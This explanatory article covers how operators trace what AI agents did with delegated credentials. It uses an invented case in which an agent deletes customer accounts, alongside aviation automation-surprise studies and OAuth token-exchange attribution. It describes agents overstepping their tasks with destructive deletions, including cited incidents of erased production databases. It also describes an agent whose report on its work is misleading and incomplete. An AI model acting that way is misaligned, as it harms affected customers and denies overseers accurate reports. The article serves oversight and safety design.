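# How operators find out what AI agents did with delegated credentials, and why

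## What an operator needs to find out

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. People use agents to write and test code, query databases, fill in web forms and change bookings. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) dates the first coding agents to around 2023 and their widespread use to early 2025. It also cites an estimate that annualised spending on AI coding applications rose from about $4.4 billion in 2025 to $34 billion by September 2026.

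Agents usually do this work with borrowed access. An engineer, for example, may let an agent use her own login, key or access token. This delegated credential lets the agent act with her authority or her employer's. The operator is the person or team that gives the agent its task and access and answers for the result. Operators sometimes discover that an agent did something they neither wanted nor expected (an "automation surprise" in research on automated systems), even though every step was within the access they had granted. Security software reports no violation in these cases, so the operator may learn of the event from a customer's complaint or a missing file, and then has to work out what happened.

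### How an agent acts

A language model by itself only produces text. If asked how many accounts a company opened in May, it can write a suitable database query but cannot run it. The scaffold, the ordinary software around the model, does that. It sends the model the request and a list of available tools. The model responds with a tool call, which is a request to run a command, query a database or use a service. The scaffold executes the call and adds the result to the text the model receives next. The model then produces another call or, when the task seems complete, a closing message. *SkVM* (2026), a paper on reusable instructions for agents, describes the same cycle and points out that the agent never touches the outside world directly. Everything passes through the scaffold, which can therefore keep a copy of every tool call, although a single call can start a script that changes thousands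 of records.

Some scaffolds also let an agent start sub-agents, which are further runs of a model with their own tasks. An agent that divides work among sub-agents is called an orchestrator.

Writers don't use the terms "scaffold" and "harness" consistently. Many prefer "harness", the newer word, but *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) finds no single definition of it. Some authors use "scaffold" for what developers assemble before a run and "harness" for the software that executes it, though in practice the contents change during the run. The AI company Anthropic treats the two words as synonyms.

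A trace is the record of one run, with messages, tool calls and results in order. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the trace from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. An agent that books flights may finish by saying the flight is booked, but the outcome depends on whether the airline's database holds a reservation. An operator who reads only the agent's final message has not checked whether that reservation exists.

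### Credentials and their scope

When a scaffold sends a query to a database, it attaches a credential. The database checks that the credential is valid and permits the operation. A credential's scope is the set of actions it technically permits.

Administrators tend to set a login's permissions to cover a person's whole job rather than a single task. An engineer who maintains customer accounts may at some point need to delete any of them, so her login always allows it, even when her current task concerns only a handful. An agent that borrows the login gets the same permissions. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) makes this point about code repositories, where a credential determines what is technically possible but not what the task permits. The paper also describes a wider version of the problem in office software. A user asks an agent to update a project in one application,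 but stored sessions and single sign-on (one login for many applications) expose other systems that the user did not have in mind.

### The case of the test accounts

In this invented example, an engineer named Dana asks an agent to remove test accounts created before March. The agent works under her database credential. It reads in a notes file that one email domain is used for tests, and it hands the deletion to a sub-agent. After 22 tool calls, 412 accounts are gone, including 37 that belonged to real customers. Each account has been sent a closure email. The agent reports, "I listed the matching accounts, removed 412 test accounts and verified the result."

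The run broke no access rule. Dana's credential permits the deletion of accounts, and the agent used it to delete accounts.

### What Dana intended, instructed and permitted

Dana wanted to remove accounts used only for testing. If asked, she would have added that customers must keep their accounts and that no customer should receive an email. She did not write this down because a colleague would not have needed to be told.

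Her instruction gave a category and a date but left out much of what she intended, including how to recognise a member of the category. All instructions have gaps of this kind, and developers try to train models to fill them sensibly. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models tells them to read a request "neither too literally nor too liberally" and to consider the deeper goal behind it and standards that the user would not think to mention. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the equivalent document for its models, calls for the user and assistant to agree on which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop to ask. The document terms this agreement a "scope of autonomy". It differs from the scope of a credential and is usually much narrower.

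What Dana permitted was wider than both. Her credential covered every account in the database, whoever owned it.

The notes file belongs to none of these. Dana did not include its contents in her request, and she may not have known the file existed. Anthropic's constitution treats text that an agent finds in a file as information to weigh, not as a command. Under that rule, the agent was free to consult the notes, but that doesn't settle whether it was reasonable to base 412 deletions on them.

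Real agents fill gaps in their instructions in the same way. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article about the company's coding agent, gives examples adapted from an internal incident log. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (lines of development in a code repository). The agent listed the branches on the remote server, built a pattern to match them and issued a delete command, though the user may have meant only the copies on the local machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it without confirming that it belonged to the user.

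The article distinguishes two ways a well-meant run can go wrong. Overeager behaviour is when the agent does more than the user would approve, for instance by using a credential it happened to find. The agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges what an action will affect, for instance by treating a shared resource as a test-only one. Dana's case looks like an honest mistake, but the deletions alone do not prove it, because an agent that had seen evidence of real customers and continued anyway would have left the same 37 gaps in the database.

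Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, turn the idea of going too far into a formal definition. Let A be the set of actions that a prompt authorises, explicitly or implicitly. An action *op* is overeager if

*op* ∉ A, and either *op* changes the environment or *op* reads from a location on a list of sensitive ones.

The second condition excludes harmless detours, such as reading an ordinary file that the task did not require. A is hard to determine because whether an action belongs to it can depend on a fact that appears in neither the prompt nor the permissions. In Dana's case, that fact is who owns each account. Deleting the account is in A for 375 of the records and outside it for 37, and the commands may look exactly alike.

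### Why no alarm sounds

Access control compares a request with a list of permissions. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a proposal for securing delegation between agents, describes the classical check as a test of whether a given party may perform a given action, and treats the action's relevance to the declared task as a separate matter. A database that applies the classical check handles the 37 deletions the same way as the other 375. The deletions succeeded, so there was no refusal error for anybody to notice.

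*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) describes how attackers can create this gap by manipulating an agent's inputs or exploiting its excessive permissions. The resulting action is formally authorised but violates what the organisation meant to allow. In Dana's case, a vague request and an unreliable note are enough to create the same gap without an attacker.

Delegation to a sub-agent makes the mismatch harder to see. The orchestrator's task arrives where a user's request normally would, so, as Anthropic observes, it looks fully authorised to the sub-agent. The orchestrator may not pass on any doubt about the notes file. OpenAI requires sub-agents to work under the same agreed limits as the agent that started them, but an agent cannot pass on a limit that nobody stated. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes an example in which a user asks only for summaries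 of invoices, an orchestrator forwards a payment request hidden in an email, and a finance sub-agent carries it out. The final service can confirm that the credential is valid, but it cannot detect that agents earlier in the chain exceeded the authority the user had given.

Several proposals would add the missing check. In *Bounded Agents*, the person who starts a session declares the task in advance. The declaration includes patterns for the resources and actions the task may involve, and a list of what the agent must leave alone. It can narrow the access that the credential gives the agent, but never widen it. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) derives a certificate similar to this declaration from the user's request. It can also turn a risky action into a draft or require confirmation, even when the action fits the request.

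Either check could stop an agent that strayed from Dana's task into the payroll records. It is much less clear that either would have prevented the deletion of the 37 customers' accounts, because deleting accounts was the task, and a pattern copied from the notes file would allow the agent to delete any account the file led it to select. A confirmation step would have given Dana a chance to stop the deletion if the request had shown her whose accounts they were.

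### How often agents exceed their task

Qu and colleagues built a benchmark of 500 harmless requests in which an agent could do the job properly or go too far. In one, a user asks an agent to tidy a directory of five files: two junk files, two project files and an old file holding the only copy of a set of production credentials. Three of the four agent products in their illustration destroyed the credentials.

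Over about 7,500 runs, how often agents exceeded their task depended heavily on the scaffold. In the three products that act freely by default, they did so in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the model. In OpenHands, which asks before continuing, they did so in 0.2% to 4.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 exceeded its task in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands and 27.7% in Claude Code.

The wording of the request also affected the rate, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Removing a paragraph that spelled out the limits of the user's consent raised the rate from 0.0% to 17.1% on 76 hand-picked scenarios with GLM-4.6 in Claude Code. On the larger and more varied set, the difference was 2.6 percentage points.

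The researchers planted a trap in every scenario, so these figures do not estimate how often such behaviour occurs in everyday use. Nor does the figure from *SNARE* (2026), which designed its scenarios to provoke such behaviour and found it in 19.51% of 10,000 runs. Both benchmarks also depend on boundaries that somebody could write down beforehand, and Dana's instruction had no such boundary.

Evidence from real use is thinner. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports on sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety pipeline had already flagged. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database. Harm that the user had not explicitly requested reached at least 7 in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions by hand, and in 2.4% of those where an automatic classifier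 reviewed the actions. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and because the report covers only flagged sessions, the share among all sessions is unknown. Agents do cause such damage. Qu and colleagues cite an agent from the software company Replit that destroyed more than 1,200 records in 2025, and another agent that erased the production database of PocketOS in 2026.

### Four questions for the operator

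Once Dana suspects that something is wrong, she needs to know what the agent did, on whose authority, why, and what she can undo.

The agent correctly reported that it removed 412 accounts. To establish what the agent did, the operator also needs the list of accounts, the commands that removed them, the emails that followed, and some assurance that the list is complete. The agent's report helps her little, since it describes all 412 as test accounts and does not mention the emails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) warns that agents may delete files silently and produce reports that conceal failures.

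A simple log will list Dana as the authority for the deletion because the database received her credential, but she typed none of the commands. She gave the agent a task, and the agent interpreted it and gave a task to the sub-agent that carried out the deletion. An investigator has to recover each of these steps to assign responsibility fairly and to find where "test accounts" became a particular set of 412 records.

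Dana may find it hardest to learn why the agent chose those records. The notes file is an obvious possible cause, but the trace shows only that the agent read it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that seemingly simple questions, such as why an agent chose a tool or changed its plan, can be impossible to answer in practice. Dana still has a practical reason to ask. If the notes file misled the agent, she can correct the file, but if the agent ignored signs that some of the accounts were in use, the next run may go wrong even with a correct file.

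What she can undo depends on the system and on how quickly she finds out. A backup may restore the 37 accounts, but the customers have already received the emails. Shi and DiFranzo use a sent message as their example of an effect that survives a technical rollback. They also examined 63 public documents about agent systems, from research papers to engineering notes. Of these, 40 clearly showed the tools through which agents act, 37 clearly showed some form of monitoring or trace, and only 2 clearly described a way to recover from a wrong action. One person did most of the classifying, the sample was not representative, and the systems may well have recovery mechanisms that the documents don't mention. Still, an operator who relied on such documents would learn far more about what an agent can do than about how to reverse its actions.

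## Automation surprise and mode confusion

Dana's discovery that 37 customers have lost their accounts is an automation surprise. Researchers learned most of what they know about such surprises from airliners. From the 1980s, pilots handed more of the flying to computers and found that a system could follow its instructions correctly and still do something nobody in the cockpit wanted.

*Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) explains these surprises through mental models, the simplified ideas of how a system behaves that operators use to decide what to do. A surprise occurs when the system behaves differently from what the operator's mental model predicts. Many surprises involve modes, which are states that change how a system responds. For example, the same cockpit dial may have one effect in cruise and another in descent. Mode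 confusion occurs when the operator is wrong about which mode the system is in.

### Studies of pilots

Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry described problems with cockpit automation in 1980, and Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" followed in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues summarise her central irony as follows: a more capable system leaves its operator less able to step in when it matters most, because the operator gets less practice and knows less about the current situation. Mica Endsley later studied the loss of situation awareness, which is a person's perception and understanding of the conditions that matter to a task. People who only watch a system tend to lose this awareness and then perform badly when they have to take over, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem.

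In a survey of Boeing 757 pilots that Wiener published in 1989, about 55% of those with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that its automation still surprised them, and about 20% agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. He summarized the most common questions in such cockpits as "What is it doing?", "Why did it do that?" and "What will it do next?" Dana asks the first two questions about actions an agent has already taken.

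Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, studied what surprised pilots about the flight management system of the Boeing 737-300, a computer that can follow a programmed route with little intervention. They sent 887 pilots at one airline a questionnaire asking for detailed descriptions of incidents, and 135 replied. Sarter also observed ten crews in fifteen simulator sessions as they learned to fly the aircraft.

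In 38 of the reports, pilots could not understand how the system calculated a descent or why it acted as it did. In 28, the system had changed mode without a command. For example, if the airspeed drifted out of range, the system could leave the mode that held a chosen rate of descent, and the rate could then change sharply. Another 54 reports concerned entries that the computer rejected. The airline was running three slightly different versions of the software, which required different formats for the same entry.

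One crew watched their aircraft fly past the point where it should have begun to descend. They eventually worked out that this happened because they had left the originally planned altitude of 31,000 feet in the computer after a controller told them to level off at 29,000. When they started the descent themselves, the computer put the aircraft into a descent of 6,000 feet per minute to regain the planned path, which set off an alert in air traffic control.

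The crews in training mastered the basics within about three sessions. In later sessions, many could follow the steps for standard tasks but had trouble predicting what the system would do in unusual cases. Sarter and Woods then designed an experiment in which 20 experienced pilots flew a simulated trip of about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with events planted along the route to test their understanding. The pilots could make the system work in standard situations, but the flights exposed hidden gaps in their understanding that could affect their performance in abnormal situations under time pressure.

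Sarter and Woods blamed incomplete mental models and weak feedback. The cockpit might display all the necessary data, but a pilot had to find, combine and interpret it while flying. An operator reading an agent's trace has a similar problem. The trace of Dana's run includes the step where the agent read the notes file, but nothing marks that step as more important than the others.

### How often surprises happen, and who notices

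In *Automation surprise*, a later survey of routine flying, De Boer and Hurts estimated from the answers of 200 Dutch airline pilots that each pilot meets about three surprises a year, rarely with serious consequences. De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, used the same survey to compare two explanations. According to Parasuraman and Manzey, operators come to trust the automation too much and stop checking it. According to Rankin, Woltjer and Field, operators keep interpreting what they see through their existing picture of the situation until the mismatch becomes too large to ignore. If complacency causes surprises, operators need to be more vigilant, but if they misread the system, they need to understand it better and practise with ambiguous situations.

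Of the 180 pilots who described a surprise, 59% said it had not changed their trust in the automation, and only 9% reported a large drop. Among the 176 who said how they discovered the surprise, 89% had noticed it themselves, 7% learned of it from an alerting system and 5% from the other pilot. De Boer and Dekker take these answers as support for the second explanation, because the complacency model predicts that pilots would lose trust and would learn of surprises from outside warnings more often.

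The paper's evidence on causes is weaker. Pilots named a system malfunction in 63% of the events. The researchers reinterpret this as misunderstanding, arguing that aircraft systems seldom malfunction. That may be right, but the pilots did not say so. The paper also puts excessive trust at 12%, but this is a percentage of the 315 reasons pilots gave. Pilots mentioned it 38 times, which is 21% of the 180 events. The paper gives 19% for lack of knowledge. If that is a percentage of events, as the 63% is, pilots named excessive trust and lack of knowledge about equally often.

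Pilots could also report only the surprises they had noticed. The survey covered the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?" A pilot can ask that because the instruments are in view while the aircraft behaves oddly. Dana was not watching when the sub-agent deleted the accounts, so the 89% figure is weak evidence of how often operators of agents catch a surprise themselves.

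### The Strasbourg accident

On 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter hit a mountain about 19.5 km from the runway while approaching Strasbourg in darkness and cloud. The Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992* (1993) records that 87 of the 96 people on board died.

The crew could set the autopilot's descent as an angle in degrees or as a vertical speed in feet per minute. A toggle-type switch changed between the two modes, according to RVS's *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg*, an account by a German research group. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992* reports that an entry of "-3.3" produced a descent at 3.3 degrees, or about 800 feet per minute, in the angle mode and a descent of 3,300 feet per minute in the vertical speed mode.

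The aircraft descended at about 3,300 feet per minute. The Commission of Investigation's *Direct Causes of the Accident* (1993) states that the investigators could not establish the reason for the high rate "with any degree of certainty", although many retellings present mode confusion as the established cause. The investigators considered it "quite probable" that the crew had either misunderstood the mode or set the wrong value, and "very improbable" that the control unit had malfunctioned. A separate chapter on the cockpit's design describes confusion of the two modes in particular as probable.

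In every scenario the Commission of Investigation considered, the crew also failed to notice that the aircraft was descending four times as fast as it should have been, with its nose abnormally low and its speed increasing. The Commission listed several reasons. The two pilots were busy lining up with the runway, they talked little and skipped many of the required cross-checks, and the displays gave little warning of such an error. The aircraft also had no system to warn them that they were approaching the ground.

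The Commission of Investigation's *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface* (1993) asked for unambiguous units on the control panel and for the target value to appear on the main flight display. The investigators had criticised the crew's cross-checking but reasoned that similar lapses could recur however well crews were trained. They also objected to showing modes as small strings of letters and digits, because a crew glancing at them could misunderstand what the autopilot was doing.

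They made these recommendations without proof of the cause, on the principle that when in doubt, one should choose the safer course. By the same reasoning, Dana could correct the notes file before she knows whether it misled the agent.

### Searching a design for surprises

Surveys and accident investigations find surprises that people have already met. Rushby shows how to look for them in a design beforehand.

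The analyst first writes the machine as a state machine, which consists of a finite set of states *S*, a starting state and a rule δ that gives the next state for each event. The operator's mental model becomes a second state machine, with states *T* and its own rule μ. The analyst then runs both on the same events. If the machine is in state *s* and the operator's model is in state *t*, an event *e* moves the pair

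(*s*, *t*) → (δ(*s*, *e*), μ(*t*, *e*)).

For each machine state *s*, a function *f* gives the belief the operator needs to predict the machine correctly. A potential surprise is any reachable pair of machine state *s* and operator belief *t* in which *t* ≠ *f*(*s*). There are at most |*S*| × |*T*| pairs, so a program can try every event from every pair it reaches until it finds a disagreement or runs out of new pairs. If it finds a disagreement, it prints the sequence of events that led there. This kind of exhaustive search is called model checking.

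Rushby's example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in simulators of the DC-9 and MD-88 airliners. One captain had clearance to climb to 5,000 feet. He set that altitude, which armed the autopilot's "capture" function to level the aircraft off there. Shortly after the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, the autopilot began the levelling-off manoeuvre and, as designed, disarmed the capture function. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb. That cancelled the manoeuvre, and with the capture function disarmed, nothing was set to stop the climb. As the aircraft passed 5,000 feet he said, "Oops, it didn't arm." It levelled off at about 5,500 feet. The capture function had armed but then disarmed itself, and the only sign was a small window changing from "ALT" to blank.

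Rushby described the autopilot with two variables, the pitch mode (how the aircraft is climbing or holding its altitude) and whether capture was armed. The pilot's mental model needed only one, whether the aircraft would stop at the selected altitude. The autopilot will level off if capture is armed or if the manoeuvre is already under way. The search found this sequence:

| Event | Pitch mode | Capture armed | Autopilot will level off | Pilot expects it to level off |
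|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No | No |
| Pilot arms capture | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | Altitude capture | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot adjusts the rate of climb | Vertical speed | No | **No** | **Yes** |

The program took 0.24 seconds on a desktop computer of the late 1990s. Leveson and Palmer had already found the fault by hand and proposed keeping the capture function armed until the aircraft reached its target altitude. Rushby searched the repaired design and found that a pilot who told the autopilot to hold its current altitude would now disarm the capture function without expecting to. After correcting that, he found that if the pilot pressed the capture button again to cancel once the manoeuvre had begun, the aircraft would level off anyway. He made one more change, and the search then covered all seven reachable states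 and found no disagreement.

Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot, whose belief about the capture function could flip at any moment. The search then found disagreements in many places. He added a light that showed whether capture was armed, and assumed the pilot would read it before every action. He also required the belief to be correct only when the pilot acted, since that was when a mistake would matter. With those changes, the search found no errors.

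Rushby acknowledges that the method has limits. He did not know whether his description matched the autopilot of a real MD-88, and nobody can observe a pilot's mental model directly, so the analyst has to assume a plausible one. The search can show that a design can confuse pilots, but it does not estimate how often this will happen. It also leaves out attention and memory problems, apart from simple slips like the one he modelled. Gelman, Feigh and Rushby later combined the method with simulation to find such problems early in a design, in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (2013).

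### An agent session with four states

The same search works on a scaffold's settings. Suppose, in a variation on the invented case, that Dana's scaffold has an approval setting. On "ask", the scaffold waits for her consent before deleting anything, and on "auto", it deletes immediately. Dana may believe the setting is either "ask" or "auto", so there are four possible combinations of setting and belief.

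| Actual setting | Dana's belief | When the agent requests a deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | Ask | The scaffold stops, as Dana expects |
| Auto | Auto | The scaffold deletes, as Dana expects |
| Auto | Ask | The scaffold deletes while Dana expects a question first |
| Ask | Auto | The scaffold waits while Dana assumes the work is going ahead |

The session starts in the top row. Dana can press a key to switch the setting, and her belief about it changes too. The scaffold can also set approval to "auto" by loading a configuration file from the project folder. If she does not see this, her belief stays the same.

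The search finds the dangerous state after one event. When the scaffold loads the file, the session moves to the third row, where the next deletion request goes through without the agent asking. If Dana then presses the key to stop the agent from asking, she switches the setting back to "ask" while believing that she has switched it to "auto". The session then moves to the fourth row, where the work stalls.

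An on-screen indicator would help less in Dana's session than Rushby's light did in the cockpit. The light was enough because the pilot took the harmful step himself and would look at the light first. In Dana's session the agent takes the harmful step, perhaps an hour after she last looked at the screen, so her belief about the approval setting has to be correct at every deletion request. The scaffold could ensure this by requiring Dana to confirm any loosening of the setting during a run. The configuration file would then have no effect by itself, and the search could reach only the two rows in which the setting and her belief agree.

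### Which parts of an agent behave like modes

Real coding agents have many more settings than this. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) lists approval prompts, permission modes, lists of allowed and forbidden commands, and flags that suppress prompts. Defaults also differ between products. OpenHands asks before continuing, so an engineer who switches from it to a product that acts freely may expect it to ask too. For the same problem in aviation, Rushby suggested checking the mental model pilots had learned on one type of aircraft against the design of another.

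Skills are reusable instruction files that an agent loads for particular kinds of work. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* examines whether their wording loosens or tightens human oversight. A skill that tells an agent to proceed without asking can change the agent's behaviour while every setting stays the same, so a display of the scaffold's settings would not show the change. For the operator, this resembles the uncommanded mode changes that pilots reported to Sarter and Woods, except that the cockpit had a display for the active mode.

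Other parts of an agent's work also fit the definition of a mode. Some coding agents have a planning phase, in which they may read but not change anything, followed by a phase in which they act. An operator can lose track of which phase a run is in, or assume that the agent will do what it planned. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for its later behaviour.

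A less visible change can occur in long runs. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so a scaffold may replace earlier messages with a summary. Suppose Dana had told the agent at the start not to touch any account with a payment history, and the summary omitted that instruction. She would believe the limit still applied, although the model no longer had it. As on the MD-88, the only sign of the change would be that something was missing.

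A developer may also update the model behind an agent. This is like the differing software versions on the 737, but harder to notice. The 737's computer rejected an entry in the wrong format, so the pilot knew immediately that something was wrong. An updated model will accept the same request as before but may interpret it differently. Sub-agents multiply these possibilities, because each may have its own permissions and its own part of the conversation. Dana could know the orchestrator's exact state and still know nothing about the sub-agent that deleted the accounts.

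The comparison fails for the model itself. Engineers designed the MD-88's pitch modes and could list them, but a language model's response depends on all the text it has received. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 10^5000 possible sequences of 1,000 tokens. Rushby described searches of tens of millions of states (about 10^7) as routine and said more advanced methods could handle vastly more, but no such method could check 10^5000 sequences one by one.

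He simplified systems with too many states by leaving out details that did not affect the question being studied. For example, an analyst studying the moment an aircraft levels off needs to know only whether it is near the selected altitude, not its exact height. This method works for an approval setting but not for an agent's interpretation of "test accounts", because nobody can say beforehand which sentence in a file or conversation will change that interpretation. The scaffold also has no variable recording that the agent treats every address at a certain domain as a test account, so it cannot display that interpretation.

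Mode confusion could therefore explain why the agent did not ask Dana before the deletion, but not why 37 customers were on the list. She was wrong about which criterion the agent would use, so she could have read every setting correctly and still been surprised.

### Whether overseeing agents erodes the skill it needs

Bainbridge's irony also concerns automation's long-term effects on operators. Mitchell and colleagues apply it to agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer." They argue that a person who delegates work to an agent has fewer chances to gather evidence, weigh alternatives and learn how the work is done. As she loses the abilities she needs to judge the agent's work, she relies more on shortcuts, such as whether an explanation reads well. The agents may also get worse, because developers train models on human feedback. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds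 confident, training can reward confident-sounding output and make the next reviewer's job harder.

Delegation can also leave people overseeing work they never learned to do. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) gives the example of a project manager who delegates technical design to an agent. The manager can check the proposals against a budget and a schedule but lacks the engineering background to judge their security.

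Little of the evidence for gradual skill loss concerns agents. Bainbridge and Endsley wrote about earlier forms of automation. Several of the more recent studies that Mitchell and colleagues cite concern chatbots, including one in which people took the fluency of ChatGPT's answers as a sign of accuracy. They also cite early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. For agents, they rely mainly on a study of experienced developers, who grew distant from the code they had to review, and on first-hand accounts from people who found supervising agents tedious. As they describe it, this material shows that people check agents' work superficially, but it does not compare the same people's ability before and after months of supervision, which would be necessary to show that they lost skill.

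Experience can also improve an operator's understanding of the automation itself. The crews Sarter observed learned its basics quickly, but both new and experienced pilots still had trouble with unusual situations. Sarter and Woods suggested that pilots could work around the features they did not understand, so they had little reason to learn more about them. Similarly, an engineer who supervises agents every day may get better at predicting their usual mistakes but forget what she needs to know about the customer database to recognise an unusual one.

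One objection Mitchell and colleagues consider is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person is expected to authorise while a plan is under way. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to adjust. The tools do differ in this way, but that does not establish how large the effects are, and the brain study they cite in reply is the one about essays.

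The paper gives three replies to the objection that better alignment will make human oversight unnecessary: nobody has shown that it will, regulations already require oversight, and training on human preferences depends on the judgement of the same people whose judgement may be declining.

They partly accept the objection that better explanations and richer audit logs will solve the problem. They think these tools help, but that readers need skill to use them, and that explanations can be wrong or lead readers to stop thinking. In Dana's case, a complete log could show that the agent selected accounts by email domain, but a reader would see the mistake only if they also knew, or thought to check, that customers used that domain.

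Their proposals for preserving skill include having people regularly do the work without an agent. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them. Organisations that recorded the results over months would have the direct measurements of reviewers' ability that the argument now lacks.

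## How records attribute an action taken with delegated credentials

Dana would probably start investigating the 412 deletions by checking the log of the system that carried them out. That log records callers by the credential sent with each request, so if the agent used Dana's login, only her name will appear. Attribution means establishing which person, agent or sub-agent took an action and on whose authority. How well Dana can do this depends largely on how her company gave the agent access.

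### Four ways to give an agent access

| How the agent gets access | What the receiving service can record | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| It uses Dana's login | Dana | Whether Dana or an agent acted |
| It uses a shared service account | The name of the account | Which agent acted, and for whom |
| It has an identity of its own | The agent | Who gave it the task |
| It presents a token that names both | Dana and the agent | Which other agents took part, unless the token lists them |

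People can lend an agent their own login without any preparation. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls this a common pattern and advises against it. An agent that runs under a person's account on her own machine can impersonate her. That undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove who took an action so that they cannot credibly deny it. In Dana's case, neither she nor the company could use the log to prove whether she had deleted the accounts herself.

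A service account is a login for software rather than a person. If the company's nightly clean-up script and three engineers' agents share one, the log lets an operator trace the deletion only to that group. The log entry suggests that software was involved, but it doesn't include Dana's name, as it would under her own login.

Giving an agent its own identity lets logs distinguish its actions from everyone else's. Companies can do this with SPIFFE, a framework that issues cryptographic identities to running programs. But if an agent serves a whole department, its identity alone doesn't show which member it was working for. NIST therefore recommends that each agent have its own identifier and credentials, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates it. If each request carries a token naming both the user and the agent, the receiving service can record both.

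### Impersonation and delegation

Many online services control access with OAuth, a standard that lets a person authorise one application to use another on her behalf without giving it her password. An authorization server issues the application an access token, a piece of data to present with each request. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, specifies how a program can trade one token for another. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, published it in January 2020 as RFC 8693.

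The specification describes two ways for a program to act for a person. Under impersonation, the program receives some or all of the person's rights, and the service cannot tell the program from the person. Under delegation, the program keeps its own identity, and the token shows that it is acting on the person's behalf.

A server can restrict an impersonation token to a few operations, a few minutes or a single use. A company could therefore closely control what an agent can do and still have no way to tell afterwards that an agent did it. A delegation token, by contrast, can contain both names but grant far more access than the task needs. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, similarly distinguishes identity binding, which establishes who acts for whom, from limits on the authority that passes to each agent.

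When a program requests a token to act for a person, it must send a subject token, which represents that person. It may also send an actor token, which represents the program itself. If it leaves out the actor token, the server can only issue a token for impersonation. Even when the program sends both, the server's policy determines whether the new token names both parties.

### The token for the test accounts

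Suppose we change the invented case so that Dana's company controls access to its customer accounts through a service that accepts these tokens. The run could then go as follows.

1. Dana logs in, and the authorization server issues a token with her as the subject. The token can include a claim (a named piece of information) called `may_act`, which lists the main agent as a party that may act for her.
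2. The main agent's scaffold sends the server Dana's token as the subject token and the agent's own token as the actor token. The server checks both, confirms that the agent may act for Dana, and returns a token that names Dana as subject and the main agent as actor.
3. The main agent hands the deletion to a sub-agent. The scaffold sends the server the token from the previous step, this time with the sub-agent's own token as the actor token. If the server's policy allows the sub-agent to act for Dana, it returns a token with the sub-agent as the current actor and the main agent as a prior one.
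4. The scaffold attaches this last token to each deletion request. The accounts service checks the token's signature, expiry time, intended recipient and scope, and then deletes the account.

The token in the last step would contain these claims:

```
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "accounts-service",
  "exp": 1776162600,
  "sub": "dana",
  "scope": "accounts.read accounts.delete",
  "act": {
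    "sub": "sub-agent-run-58",
    "act": {
      "sub": "main-agent-run-57"
    }
  }
}
```

The first three claims specify the server that issued the token, the service that should accept it and the time it expires, in seconds since the start of 1970. Dana is the subject (`sub`), and `scope` lists the operations the token permits. The outer `act` claim identifies the current actor, and the `act` claim inside it identifies the agent that held the authority before. Each further delegation would add a layer, and the earliest agent would always be the innermost.

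Jones and colleagues require a service to consider only the top-level claims and the current actor when it decides whether to allow a request. The prior actors in this history are "informational only". The accounts service could refuse the deletion because it does not accept requests from the sub-agent, but not because the main agent is listed as a prior actor.

Dana can use the nested names because she is investigating, not controlling access, but she should be careful about what she infers from them. The server's signature covers the whole token, so a sub-agent cannot rewrite the history without invalidating the token. However, the history may be incomplete from the start. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, point out that RFC 8693 has no common rules for preserving, extending or validating the chain over successive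 exchanges. One server might keep every prior actor and another only the latest, so the main agent's absence from a token would not prove that the sub-agent took its task directly from Dana. A server may also add a layer each time the same agent exchanges its token, perhaps to obtain a narrower scope, so three layers can represent two agents.

The exchange also leaves the old and new tokens largely independent. If Dana cancelled her original token halfway through the run, the sub-agent's token could keep working until it expired, unless the company had built its systems to pass on the cancellation. The log would then show deletions on Dana's authority after she had withdrawn it. Tokens in the specification's examples last from one minute to one hour, which limits how long the sub-agent could keep acting.

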